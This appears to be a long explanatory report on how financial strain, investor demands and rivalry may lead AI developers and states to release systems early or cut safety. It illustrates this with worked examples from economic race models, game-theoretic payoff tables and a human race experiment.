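# Whether economic pressure leads firms and states to rush AI

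## What economic pressure is and how it could change a decision to release

An organisation is under economic pressure when it loses money, resources or position by taking its time. Many people worry that this pressure leads companies and governments to deploy artificial intelligence (AI) systems before testing them properly, or to build more capable systems faster than researchers can make them safe. Some people who build AI systems share this worry. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in 2026 for an international means of slowing development, and acknowledged in it that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure".

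The claim that economic pressure leads firms and states to rush AI is plausible but not self-evident. A company that sells a faulty product may lose customers, and a company short of money may cancel a risky project instead of hurrying it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause a catastrophe for civilisation, treats reduced safety as a possible but not inevitable result of competition, because liability, coordination between developers and the commercial value of reliable systems can all change the outcome.

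### Four kinds of pressure and two outcomes

Financial strain is a shortage of cash or borrowing capacity relative to what an organisation must pay. A bakery that makes a profit over the year is still under financial strain if its rent is due two weeks before its largest customer pays. Resource scarcity is a shortage of inputs, as when a builder has plenty of money but cannot get bricks until spring. Competitive pressure is the loss an organisation expects if a rival moves first. Two people opening cafés on the same street each expect to lose regulars if the other opens first. Investor pressure is demand for growth or returns from shareholders, lenders or prospective buyers in a coming share sale. The owner of a small gym chain faces it when her backers want ten new branches before they invest more.

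These pressures often occur together, but they don't have to. A rich company can have fierce rivals, and a public hospital with no rivals can run out of money. They also don't all obviously push towards speed. A developer that cannot get enough chips will, if anything, build its next model more slowly. The shortage may still hurt safety, because testing and serving customers use the same chips. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model in which competing AI developers each divide their computing power between serving customers, research on more capable models and safety research, so using more for one leaves less for the others.

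Hasty deployment means putting a system to use before completing the testing and safeguards that its maker or user would have chosen without economic pressure. For example, a café owner deploys hastily if she opens before the electrician has come back to check the wiring because she cannot pay another month's rent without sales. An owner who would have skipped the check anyway is careless, but not because of economic pressure.

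Racing means sacrificing safety to go faster because a rival might get there first. Two taxi drivers who spot the same passenger and both accelerate are racing. Hasty deployment doesn't require a rival, since a government office might rush a system into use just to save on salaries. AI developers can also race without releasing anything, by hurrying a model's training or its internal deployment, meaning their use of a new model in their own work before or without public release. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, puts racing and unsafe release under one heading, which describes developers or states competing by developing and deploying AI rapidly and so becoming more likely to release unsafe systems. Racing can lead to unsafe release in this way, but a study of one does not necessarily cover the other.

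### Two opposite predictions for an organisation under strain

Suppose an organisation is running out of money. Does it take more risks or fewer? There are respectable theories behind both answers.

Economic pressure could lead a firm to take more risk when its owners have nothing left to lose. Take a firm that owes $100m and has assets worth $80m. If it plays safe, its lenders take everything and its owners get nothing. Suppose it can instead make a bet with a 10% chance of gaining $50m and a 90% chance of losing $30m. On average the bet loses $22m. But the owners get $30m if it succeeds, and if it fails they get nothing, as they would have anyway. The bet therefore benefits the owners at the lenders' expense. Economists call this "gambling for resurrection", which means taking a bad bet because only a big win can save the organisation. For an AI developer, the bet might be an early release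 that either wins the market or ends in a scandal.

Retrenchment is the opposite response, in which an organisation cuts back and avoids risk. Managers have a reason to retrench because they may lose their jobs if the firm fails, and they, not the shareholders, take most of the decisions. Lenders also watch a weak borrower closely. Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) made a psychological argument in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*. Drawing on earlier research, they proposed that individuals, groups and organisations under threat all take in less information, attend to fewer things and concentrate control in fewer hands, and so fall back on whatever they have practised most. That habit may not be a cautious one, since a software company that has always shipped quickly and repaired later may respond to a threat by shipping quickly. DeBode and Mazzei (2025), in *Old Habits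 Die Hard*, a review of the research that followed, still ask scholars to clarify which threats produce the rigid response.

Some evidence supports each prediction. *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?* covers American banks in 1985–1994 and 2005–2014, two periods that included financial crises and had different rules on bank capital. In both periods, distressed banks made fewer new loans, issued shares and cut dividends. They did so to a similar extent despite the different rules, which suggests that something besides regulation held them back. Aretz, Banerjee and Pryshchepa (2019), in *In the Path of the Storm*, studied American industrial firms after hurricanes. Moderately distressed firms moved into riskier and less valuable lines of business. Highly distressed firms did not, because they had broken the terms of their loans and their creditors had gained a say in their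 decisions. The two predictions can therefore both be right about different firms, depending largely on who controls a firm when it runs short of money.

### A rule for one more month of testing

It helps to have one place in which to enter all these forces. The rule below is this report's own bookkeeping device. It is not an established result, and it does not assume that executives sit down and calculate with it. A developer with a finished system waits another month if

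Δp × min(D, E) ≥ λR + Δw × V

The left side is what the owners gain by waiting. Δp is how much a month of testing lowers the probability of an accident. D is the loss the firm would bear in an accident, including compensation, fines and lost customers. E is the most its owners can lose. The rule uses min(D, E), the smaller of the two, because under limited liability any loss beyond what the owners have put in falls on somebody else. Lawyers call a party that cannot pay for the harm it causes "judgment proof". *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models accidents involving such parties, and the cap in the rule is based on the same idea.

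The right side is what the firm loses by waiting. R is the revenue it loses in the month. λ is the value of a dollar now, which equals 1 for a firm with enough cash and rises above 1 when cash is short, for instance because the firm would otherwise have to borrow on terrible terms. Δw is how much waiting reduces the firm's chance of being first, and V is the prize for being first.

Financial strain raises λ, and near insolvency it also lowers E. Competitive pressure raises Δw or V. Investors who want to see sales before a share offering also raise λ, because managers then value a dollar booked this quarter more than one booked next year. Resource scarcity may lower Δp, because a month of testing with too few chips or staff finds fewer faults, or it may raise R, if the chips that run the tests could have served paying customers.

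The numbers in this example are invented. A month of testing lowers the probability of an accident by 1 percentage point. An accident would cost the firm $50bn, and its owners have $100bn to lose. The month's revenue is $200m, and λ is 1. Waiting the month lowers the firm's chance of being first by 1 percentage point, and the prize for being first is $20bn.

| Case | Gain from waiting | Cost of waiting | Decision |
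|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 1% × $50bn = $500m | $200m + 1% × $20bn = $400m | Wait |
| Cash is short: λ = 2 | $500m | $400m + $200m = $600m | Release |
| Owners have less to lose: E = $30bn | 1% × $30bn = $300m | $400m | Release |
| A rival is closer: Δw = 2 points | $500m | $200m + $400m = $600m | Release |
| Cash is short and customers would leave: λ = 2, D = $80bn | 1% × $80bn = $800m | $400m + $200m = $600m | Wait |

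The three cases that end in release differ from the starting case only in the firm's circumstances. The system is just as dangerous, and the month of testing would have done just as much good. The thresholds for release are λ = 1.5, E = $40bn and Δw = 1.5 points, when each variable is changed alone.

In the last row, the firm is short of cash but still waits, because an accident would now drive its customers away and that threat outweighs its need for this month's revenue. Similarly, one expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* wrote that developers will want to avoid an "AI Three Mile Island", after the American reactor accident of 1979, for fear of a backlash from the public and regulators. But the threat deters only owners who still have something to lose. If E is $30bn, raising D from $50bn to $80bn changes nothing, because the owners can lose only $30bn either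 way.

It also matters when the firm would pay for an accident. The rule applies λ to revenue but not to damages, so it effectively assumes that the firm pays after its cash shortage has passed. If it had to pay while cash was still short, the owners would have to count those dollars double as well. In the second row, the gain from waiting would then be $1bn against a cost of $600m, and the firm would wait. The same strain can therefore lead to a gamble or a delay, depending on whether the owners expect to pay for a failure now, later or never. The rule cannot represent a firm that shelves the product altogether, the plainest form of retrenchment, because it offers only a choice between releasing this month and releasing next month.

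Δp, the reduction in accident probability from waiting, is also uncertain. Early tests tend to find the obvious faults, so each further month usually reduces the risk by less. At the starting values, the firm stops waiting once another month would lower the accident probability by less than 0.8 points. Delay can even be harmful. In Gan's model, a slower pace gives safety researchers more time to learn but adds months of exposure to the systems already in use, and under some assumptions the added exposure outweighs the benefit of learning.

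### Harm that falls on other people

The rule includes only gains and losses to the firm and its owners. It leaves out externalities, which are harms or benefits to people other than the one who decides. Suppose the accident in the example would cost outsiders another $150bn that the firm never has to pay. Someone who cared about everybody's losses equally would then value a month's testing at 1% of $200bn, or $2bn, and would wait in every row of the table. That calculation should also include the benefits lost by waiting. If the system helps doctors find tumours, for example, patients lose something with each month of delay. The prize mostly cancels out, because when one firm loses it by coming second, another firm gains it.

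A firm can therefore follow the rule perfectly, without panic or a cash shortage, and still release too early from everyone else's point of view. Economic pressure then widens the gap between the firm's release date and the date that would be best for everyone else. Gan's model has a similar rule, a "hurdle", which is the reduction in danger that makes a developer accept one more month of delay. Gan assumes that a catastrophe caused by any one developer destroys what all of them have at stake. Even so, each developer counts only its own share of the danger that its speed adds, while it alone gets the better odds of winning.

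### How much being first is worth

The term Δw × V depends on a first-mover advantage, the extra gain from arriving before a rival. Lieberman (2010), in the encyclopedia entry *first mover advantage*, treats this advantage as conditional, though business schools once taught it as a fact. He argues that a pioneer can defend its lead only if it can keep its technology to itself, seize scarce resources early, make it hard for customers to switch, or offer a product that becomes more useful as more people use it. He adds that a technological lead is hard to keep where technology changes quickly, because rivals get more chances to overtake the pioneer. Montgomery and Lieberman (1988), in *First Movers Advantages*, list several advantages of entering later: a firm can free-ride on the pioneer's investments, wait until uncertainty about the technology and the market has cleared, enter when the technology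 changes direction, and exploit the pioneer's slowness to adapt.

UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* describes several studies in which the first companies in a market often failed or lost their advantage. Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis found in 1993 that nearly half of all market pioneers had failed and were missing from researchers' samples, so the samples counted many followers as pioneers. William Boulding and Markus Christen found in 2003 that being first lowered long-run profits on average. In European mobile telephony, the pioneers of second-generation networks lost their advantage in both market share and profit when the third generation arrived. After almost forty years, Lieberman concludes that being first is better "in some circumstances".

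It is unclear whether AI is one of those circumstances. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites an estimate by Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, that freely downloadable models trail the leading closed American ones by little more than four months, which does not look like a lead that anyone can lock in. The counterargument is that AI models help with AI research, so a small lead might grow, and none of the older studies covers a product that helps to build its own successor. The decision to release depends on how much executives believe the prize is worth, even if they overrate it. In the case with the closer rival, a firm that thinks the prize is worth $20bn releases. If it thought the prize was worth $10bn, the cost of waiting would fall to $400m and it would wait.

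### What would count as evidence

To show that economic pressure caused a hasty release, one has to show that the firm would have decided differently without it. A fast release does not show this, because the tests may have gone well, the product may be harmless, or the firm may have been careless all along. A slow release does not rule out an effect of pressure either, because the firm might have waited longer with more cash or fewer rivals. Pressure can also exist without changing the decision. In the example, a rise in λ from 1 to 1.4 brings the cost of waiting to $480m, and the firm still waits.

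Nobody can observe the same firm with and without the pressure, so researchers look for other comparisons. Hurricanes were useful to Aretz and colleagues because they hit firms whether or not the managers already like risk. If the firms hit then behave differently from similar firms elsewhere, the strain is a more likely cause than the managers' temperament. Research on pioneers has the same difficulty, since strong firms may be both more likely to go first and more likely to prosper. UCLA Anderson Review describes a 2023 proposal by Richard Makadok and Kubilay Cirik to compare each pioneer with an estimate of how it would have done had it not gone first. Testimony is weaker evidence, but it has some value. The AI employees who signed the petition are closer to the decisions than any outsider, but a general statement about pressure does not identify a particular release that would otherwise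 have come later.

A single case rarely shows how much economic pressure affected a decision. On 30 November 2026, eleven days after a stock-market debut that raised $81bn, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced that it was delaying the training of its latest model by at least six weeks to improve safety (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The company may have been able to wait because it had just raised so much money, in which case λ was low. It may also have slowed down despite having just acquired many impatient shareholders. Both explanations fit the dates, and choosing between them would require knowing what Anthropic would have done that month without the share sale.

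## How rivalry trades safety for speed

In the rule for one more month of testing, the loss from falling behind is fixed. In a race, it depends on what rivals do, and they face the same decision. Game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium in such cases, a set of choices in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. An equilibrium may still be bad for everyone. When people in the front rows of a theatre stand up to see better, the people behind them have to stand too, and everyone ends up less comfortable with no better view.

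Models of AI races derive their conclusions from assumptions about what developers want and can do. They can show that an argument is consistent and which facts it depends on, but not that any company reasons this way.

### Cutting safety to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models teams that each want to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random ability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its ability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the losers' precautions.

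A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e stands for "enmity". At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Between companies, e would mostly reflect the commercial loss from coming second, so it measures competitive pressure.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, and that all n teams have chosen the same s. One team considers trimming its safety by a small amount, ε. The trim raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains ε × s × e/μ. But the trim also makes its AI more dangerous, which matters if the team would have won anyway. That happens with probability 1/n, so the trim costs ε/n. Teams stop trimming when the gain equals the cost:

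s = μ / (e × n)

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. More teams mean less safety because, at any given safety level s, a team gains as much from a small cut in safety against nine rivals as against one, but is less likely to suffer from it. One of two equal teams would suffer from its own carelessness half the time, and one of ten only a tenth of the time.

Now suppose that every team can see every other team's ability. The ablest team wins, but it has to keep the runner-up from cutting safety to catch up. If the leader chooses safety level s and is ahead in ability by Δ, the runner-up must lower its own safety to s − Δ to draw level. It would then expect a payoff of s − Δ, compared with s × (1 − e) if it let the leader win. The runner-up holds back only if s is at most Δ/e, so the leader chooses that level. The larger its lead, the more safety the leader can maintain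 without being overtaken.

With μ = 1 and e = 1, the probabilities of disaster are:

| Number of teams | Nobody knows anyone's ability | Everybody knows everyone's ability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

With two teams, the average lead is one third, so information lowers average safety from one half to one third. Adding teams shrinks the average lead further. Lower stakes help a great deal. If e, which measures the stakes, falls to 0.5, two uninformed teams choose complete safety, and two informed teams have a 42% risk of disaster.

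Adding teams can also lower the risk. When each team knows only its own ability, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five. This happens only when ability matters much more than cutting corners. In that case, breaking up a large developer would not necessarily make the race more dangerous.

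The percentages depend on the chosen values of μ and e, so only whether they rise or fall is informative. The teams also choose only once, can't drop out and have unlimited resources.

### More firms, and more resources for each

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) adds a limit on firms' resources. The firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at or above human level. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the probability that AGI ends in catastrophe.

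When more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes to speed. A lone firm gains from speed only by succeeding sooner. A firm with one equal rival can also take the rival's half of the chances of winning, and a firm with nine equal rivals can take up to nine tenths. Each firm therefore has more to gain from speed when it has more rivals, although the industry still has only one prize.

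In a crowded enough market, firms race to build AGI even when they expect a loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the winner gains $100bn if there is no catastrophe, a catastrophe costs every firm $40bn whether or not it took part, and the probability of catastrophe is 25%. With five equal firms, each expects to gain $15bn from the prize and lose $10bn from a catastrophe, so AGI is worth $5bn to it. With ten, each expects to gain only $7.5bn and still lose $10bn, so all ten would prefer that nobody built AGI. But a firm that drops out on its own gives up its $7.5bn and still faces nearly the same risk of catastrophe. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

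More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. They also make it safer if the market is smaller than the size at which the expected value of AGI turns negative, and more dangerous if the market is larger than that.

The same invented numbers illustrate a likely reason. Assume that the danger depends on the proportions in which a firm divides its resources, so that giving every firm proportionally more only shortens the race. A firm will sacrifice safety for speed if winning now is much better than racing on. Winning now is worth $65bn, which is 75% of the prize, less $10bn for the danger. With two firms, each expects $27.5bn from the race as a whole. If the end is far off, a firm may value that $27.5bn at half, or about $14bn, so winning now is better by about $51bn. More chips bring the end closer. If the firm then values the $27.5bn at 80%, or $22bn, the advantage of winning now falls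 to $43bn, and the firm has less reason to sacrifice safety.

With ten firms, each expects to lose $2.5bn. As the end of the race gets closer, the value of continuing to race falls from −$1.25bn to −$2bn. This raises the advantage of winning now from $66.25bn to $67bn, so every firm shifts resources towards speed.

A chip shortage would therefore delay AGI in any market, but it would make AGI safer only in a market with many firms. With only a few, it would make AGI less safe. This weakens the case for rationing computing power to make AI safer, and Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. It is hard to tell which case applies to today's developers. Counting them isn't enough, because the number of firms at which the effect reverses depends on how much they value the prize and fear the catastrophe.

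### Releasing too early and waiting too long

Developers can also race to release a finished system. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms over two periods. Each firm can release its system immediately, or spend the first period on beta testing, which gives imperfect information about safety, and then decide whether to release. A release shows everyone whether the system is safe, and the firm can withdraw an unsafe one. The firm pays for only part of any harm. A firm that releases before its rival gets a larger share of the market.

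Choi and colleagues assume that an early release loses money on average, before counting its effects on later periods. They compare the firms' choices with those that would maximise their joint profit. If beta tests are perfect, the firms learn nothing from an early release that a test would not show, so waiting would maximise joint profit. Competition can still lead both to release early, since each wants the larger market share. The temptation grows with the first-mover advantage. It also grows when the two systems are alike, because an early lead in market share is most profitable when both products turn out to be safe and compete in the second period. AI developers build on similar methods, so their systems may well share faults.

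Some premature releases happen only because a firm fears that its rival will release first. Suppose two firms would each earn 5 if both waited and 2 if both released early. If only one released early, it would earn 4 and the other 1. A firm that expects its rival to wait will also wait, because 5 is better than 4. But if it thinks its rival is about to release, it will release too, because 2 is better than 1. Both waiting and both releasing are equilibria, so a rumour could be enough to start the race. If a lone early release earned 6 instead of 4, each firm would release early whatever it expected the other to do.

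Choi and colleagues also find that firms can be too slow to release. When beta tests are poor and the two systems are similar, each firm would like its rival to release first and discover the faults, so fewer firms release early than would maximise joint profit. For a given first-mover advantage, as the systems become more likely to be unsafe, the market moves from premature release to this free-riding, and finally to a point where neither firm would release early even if the two cooperated. Fear of failure can therefore slow a market even when firms compete. This delay can be good for society, which does best when both firms wait if the harm to society is large and later profits don't count for too much.

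These results depend on the developer being able to withdraw an unsafe product. It can switch off an online service, but it can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

### When rivals can slow down together

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that react to each other and can change speed at any moment, anywhere from a pause to full speed. Safety research moves a safety line forward at a constant speed, g, which is slower than full speed. While the more advanced firm is past the line, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at the lower rate β.

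Whether the firms race depends on how dangerous racing is. Fudenberg and Koh express this danger as an "effective hazard," the constant rate of disaster that would make a race from the safety line worth as much as the actual race. In the actual race, the danger may rise as the firms move away from the line.

| Effective hazard | Equilibria | Cutoffs if α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½ |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, with no lasting joint pacing | Below 0.5 |
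| Between the cutoffs | Racing and pacing are both possible | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not racing at all times | Above 1 |

The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth the two firms get when both race instead of keeping to the safety line. If the hazard is below this cutoff, both firms race because they expect to earn more that way, and an agreement to slow down would not make them richer. Other people might still want them to slow down, since a disaster in the model costs the firms only their profits.

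Between the cutoffs, each firm's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. In one example, the effective hazard is 0.9 and the leader starts with a small lead. If the rival never slows down, the leader gets 0.3448 from racing at once and 0.3396 from waiting at the safety line until the rival catches up and then racing, so it races at once, for a gain of about 1.5%. If the rival would also slow down after catching up, both firms would do better by pacing. Above the upper cutoff, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even against a rival that always races, because the danger it avoids outweighs the lead it loses.

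Faster safety progress and greater patience both favour pacing. Patient firms give more weight to the higher danger that comes later in a race. Fudenberg and Koh don't model cash, but financial strain makes firms impatient, so it could lead two firms that would have paced to race instead, even if the technology stayed the same.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. Suppose firms see each other's models only when they are released, some time after they are built. If pacing means half speed, a firm that cheats for six months before its rival notices gains the equivalent of three months at full speed. The rival can then start racing too, but the cheater keeps its lead. When the hazard is high enough for pacing to be possible but always stays below the upper cutoff, pacing survives only if the delay between building and release is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by committing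 to reveal their internal progress, for example through an outside evaluator with access to unreleased models.

This seems to contradict the finding of Armstrong and colleagues that information makes a race more dangerous, but the two models differ in what teams can do with the information. In the 2013 model, teams learn who is ahead and then choose once, so knowing that the race is close only tempts them to cut corners. In the 2026 model, firms can see a rival speed up and respond, so a firm gains less by cheating. Publishing a ranking of developers' abilities and monitoring an agreed pace could therefore have opposite effects.

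### How much faster a race might be

Gan's scenario covers a "takeoff period", which begins with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers get through this period in 18 months if they race, but would take 69 months under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff.

Two forces cause the gap: each of the three developers counts only its third of the added danger, and each competes to arrive first, which Gan calls the contest. Removing them separately gives these results:

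| Situation | Computing power used for capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 75% |
| No contest, but each developer ignores the others' danger | 0.33% | 12% |
| Contest, but each developer counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 6% |

Removing the contest first lowers the probability of catastrophe by 63 of the 69 percentage points in the total gap, so the contest seems to explain 91% of the gap. Making developers count all the danger first lowers the probability to 33%, and removing the contest then closes only 39% of the original gap. The average of the two shares is 65%. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A developer that counts a third of the danger acts as if each gain from speed were three times as large. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest's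 share is 69% when it is removed first and 20% when it is removed second. The average is then 44%, so the ignored harm to other developers explains more of the gap than the contest does.

These figures depend on assumptions and are not estimates of what would happen. Gan took the 18 months, the 75% and the number of developers from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, whose figures are judgments. He also assumed that racing developers would put half of their computing power into capability research, and set the strength of the contest to produce that result. The 69 months follows from the 18 months and many other assumptions. If the takeoff period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest reproduces the assumed race. The payoffs also leave out revenue from customers, which would give real developers a reason to put computing power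 elsewhere.

More developers raise the risk in this scenario too. Two developers take about 28 months, with a 53% probability of catastrophe, while four or five take under 15 months, with an 81% probability. Each new developer brings its own computing power, so the scenario does not show the effect of dividing a fixed amount among more firms. The result also depends on the assumption that total danger at a given research share stays the same as developers join. If each developer instead adds its own danger, developers may put less into research as their number grows, although total risk still rises in the cases that Gan calculated. Across the models, more rivals usually mean more danger, but the mechanisms differ and the size of the effect is unknown.

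The models' results differ more on what happens when one developer slows down alone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm that credibly commits to caution can lead its competitors to slow down too, and UChicago Harris reports that a public project that put safety first could have a similar effect. In Gan's scenario, when one of three developers adopts the pace of the common rule, the others cut their research only from 50% to 35% of computing power, and the industry gets 27% of the safety benefit of a rule that binds everyone. If the prize were smaller, the rivals could respond to slight restraint by speeding up. The benefit of extra safety work is also limited. When Gan made every developer raise its safety share from 5% to 25%, they also raced faster, and the risk fell only from 75% to 54%.

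### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

People who argue for racing often describe AI as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects this view, arguing mainly that racing is not in a country's or company's own interest because it raises the risks, brings smaller rewards than its supporters expect and makes opponents more likely to race. By this argument, one side may prefer to stop even if the other continues.

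Invented payoffs can test the objection. Two sides can each build AGI or stop. Winning safely is worth +10, losing to a rival's safe AGI is −10, and a catastrophe is −90 for both. If neither builds, both get 0. If both build, each has an even chance of winning. The probability of catastrophe is initially the same whether one side builds or both do.

| One side's expected payoff | 5% chance of catastrophe | 20% chance of catastrophe |
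|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 |
| It builds alone | +5 | −10 |
| Both build | −4.5 | −18 |
| Only the other builds | −14 | −26 |

If the chance of catastrophe is 5%, this is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side prefers building alone to mutual restraint and prefers joining the race to watching the other build. At 20%, a side that trusts the other to stop also prefers to stop, so both stopping and both building are equilibria, as in the fear-of-missing-out example. With these payoffs the switch happens at 10%, and it happens at a lower probability if a catastrophe is worse.

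But even at 20%, a side whose rival is certain to build still does better by building (−18) than by staying out (−26). Raising the danger further doesn't change this, because the catastrophe is equally likely and equally bad for the side that stays out. The strong form of the objection therefore fails on these payoffs, as long as joining the race adds nothing to the danger.

That condition is doubtful. If the other side can work more carefully when nobody is chasing it, joining the race makes a catastrophe more likely. Suppose the danger is 20% when one side builds alone. Stopping becomes the better reply to a determined rival once a race between the two would raise the danger above about 29%. If the penalty for losing the race is zero instead of 10, that threshold falls to about 24%. The added danger from racing can therefore make stopping the better choice, but only if one side's withdrawal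 noticeably reduces the danger. In a race between two states, each might believe its withdrawal would have that effect. One of ten similar companies has much less reason to believe this, since the other nine would still be racing.

Mistrust, however, gives developers a reason to hurry. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, adds a "saviour premium" for developers that think they are safer than their rivals. If a side puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% in its own hands and 20% in its rival's, and a catastrophe has a payoff of −90, the difference adds 9 points to its incentive to win the race. If both sides believe they are the safer one, at least one of them is wrong, but each still has a moral argument for hurrying.

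### Would a small disaster slow the race?

Tan goes further and claims that the size of a shared catastrophe does not affect when rivals deploy AGI. In the simplest version of his model, the first firm to deploy pays a cost, I, and gets a prize, V, if the system is safe, which has probability π. If the system is unsafe, both firms lose D. Going first is worth πV − (1 − π)D − I, and coming second is worth −(1 − π)D. The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both cases and cancels out, so a firm prefers to go first whenever πV is greater than I.

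Suppose that deployment costs $10bn, the system is safe with probability 80% and a catastrophe would cost each firm $100bn. Firms then compete to deploy once the prize exceeds $12.5bn, but deployment is profitable on average only above $37.5bn. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region". If the catastrophe would cost each firm $200bn, firms still deploy at $12.5bn, but deployment is profitable on average only above $62.5bn. Greater danger therefore widens the range of prizes over which racing loses money on average, but doesn't cause more racing. In the $100bn case, sharing the prize would eliminate the region if the firm that comes second got 40% of the value.

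The catastrophe cancels out of a firm's decision only if somebody is going to deploy now. If the rival would also wait, a firm that waits avoids the danger for now, and D affects its decision again. Tan accepts this for the period before a race. He cites a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which cooperation becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the first-mover advantage, and replies that his own model describes a race already under way. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that share the disaster can stop in the middle of a race, and a greater danger still makes them more likely to pace. The cancellation therefore comes from Tan's assumption that rivals will not wait for each other, since sharing the catastrophe is not enough to produce it.

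Tan predicts from his result that "warning shots", meaning disasters too small to threaten civilisation, will not slow the race, because the winner would still take everything. This doesn't quite follow even from his own formula. Developers might learn from a warning shot that a catastrophe would be worse than they thought, which would change D without affecting their decision. But they might also learn that their systems are less safe than they thought. If π falls from 80% to 40%, the minimum prize for which they would deploy rises from $12.5bn to $25bn, so a firm that expected $20bn would now wait.

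Tan's model implies that after a serious accident, developers with close rivals will keep to their planned training and release dates unless a rule binds all of them. If they slow down voluntarily and their rivals do the same rather than taking the lead, that would favour Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which bad news about the danger can make pacing possible. The pauses of 2026 offer an early test, but a pause is evidence against Tan's model only if an accident prompted it and it delayed work that the developer would otherwise have done. A two-week stop to repair security would not qualify if the developer then made up the lost time.

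## Falling behind or close to failure: when organisations gamble and when they retrench

In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, the leader has to keep the runner-up from cutting safety to catch up. The model assumes that the runner-up would cut safety if doing so benefited it. Real people and companies that fall behind might take more risks, copy their rivals or become more careful. A company running out of money faces a similar choice even if it has no rival.

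### People in a race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online and asked each to play a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and also earned the player more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth onwards had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest by the end won 100 points, or the two split the prize if they tied.

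A winner or tied player could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Under these rules, a single Unsafe choice can greatly increase a player's expected score. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, two players who always choose Safe tie and get 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, she finishes half a step ahead and expects 103 points, even with a setback risk of about 7%, while her rival gets 8.6. A player who sees the other choose Unsafe therefore has good reason to respond.

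Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before running the experiment. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and they expected each person's taste for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to help explain that person's choices. The data supported neither prediction. People chose Unsafe about equally often at 60% and 90%. People in the 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe more often in simple comparisons, but the difference is not statistically significant in the regressions.

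The finding in the paper's title comes from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest pattern in it concerns the rival's last move. When a player had just chosen Safe, the odds that she would now choose Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if her rival had just chosen Unsafe. The evidence on race position is weaker, and it changes with the way the regression is set up:

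| Regression | Change in the odds of choosing Unsafe per step ahead | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Separate effects only | +11% | 0.05 to 0.1 |
| Separate effects, plus the player's first move | +7% | above 0.1 |
| With interactions, after both chose Safe | −21% | 0.113 |
| With interactions, plus the player's first move, after both chose Safe | −26% | 0.048 |
| Preregistered type of model, after both chose Safe | −25% | 0.064 |

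The p-value is the probability of an estimate at least this far from zero if position had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05. Only one of the five p-values is below 0.05, and that estimate applies only after a round in which both players chose Safe. If the player had just chosen Unsafe and her rival Safe, the same regression implies that being a step further ahead raises her odds of choosing Unsafe again by about 19%. Players who like Unsafe tend to get ahead because Unsafe is faster, so it is hard to separate the effect of position from the habits that led to it.

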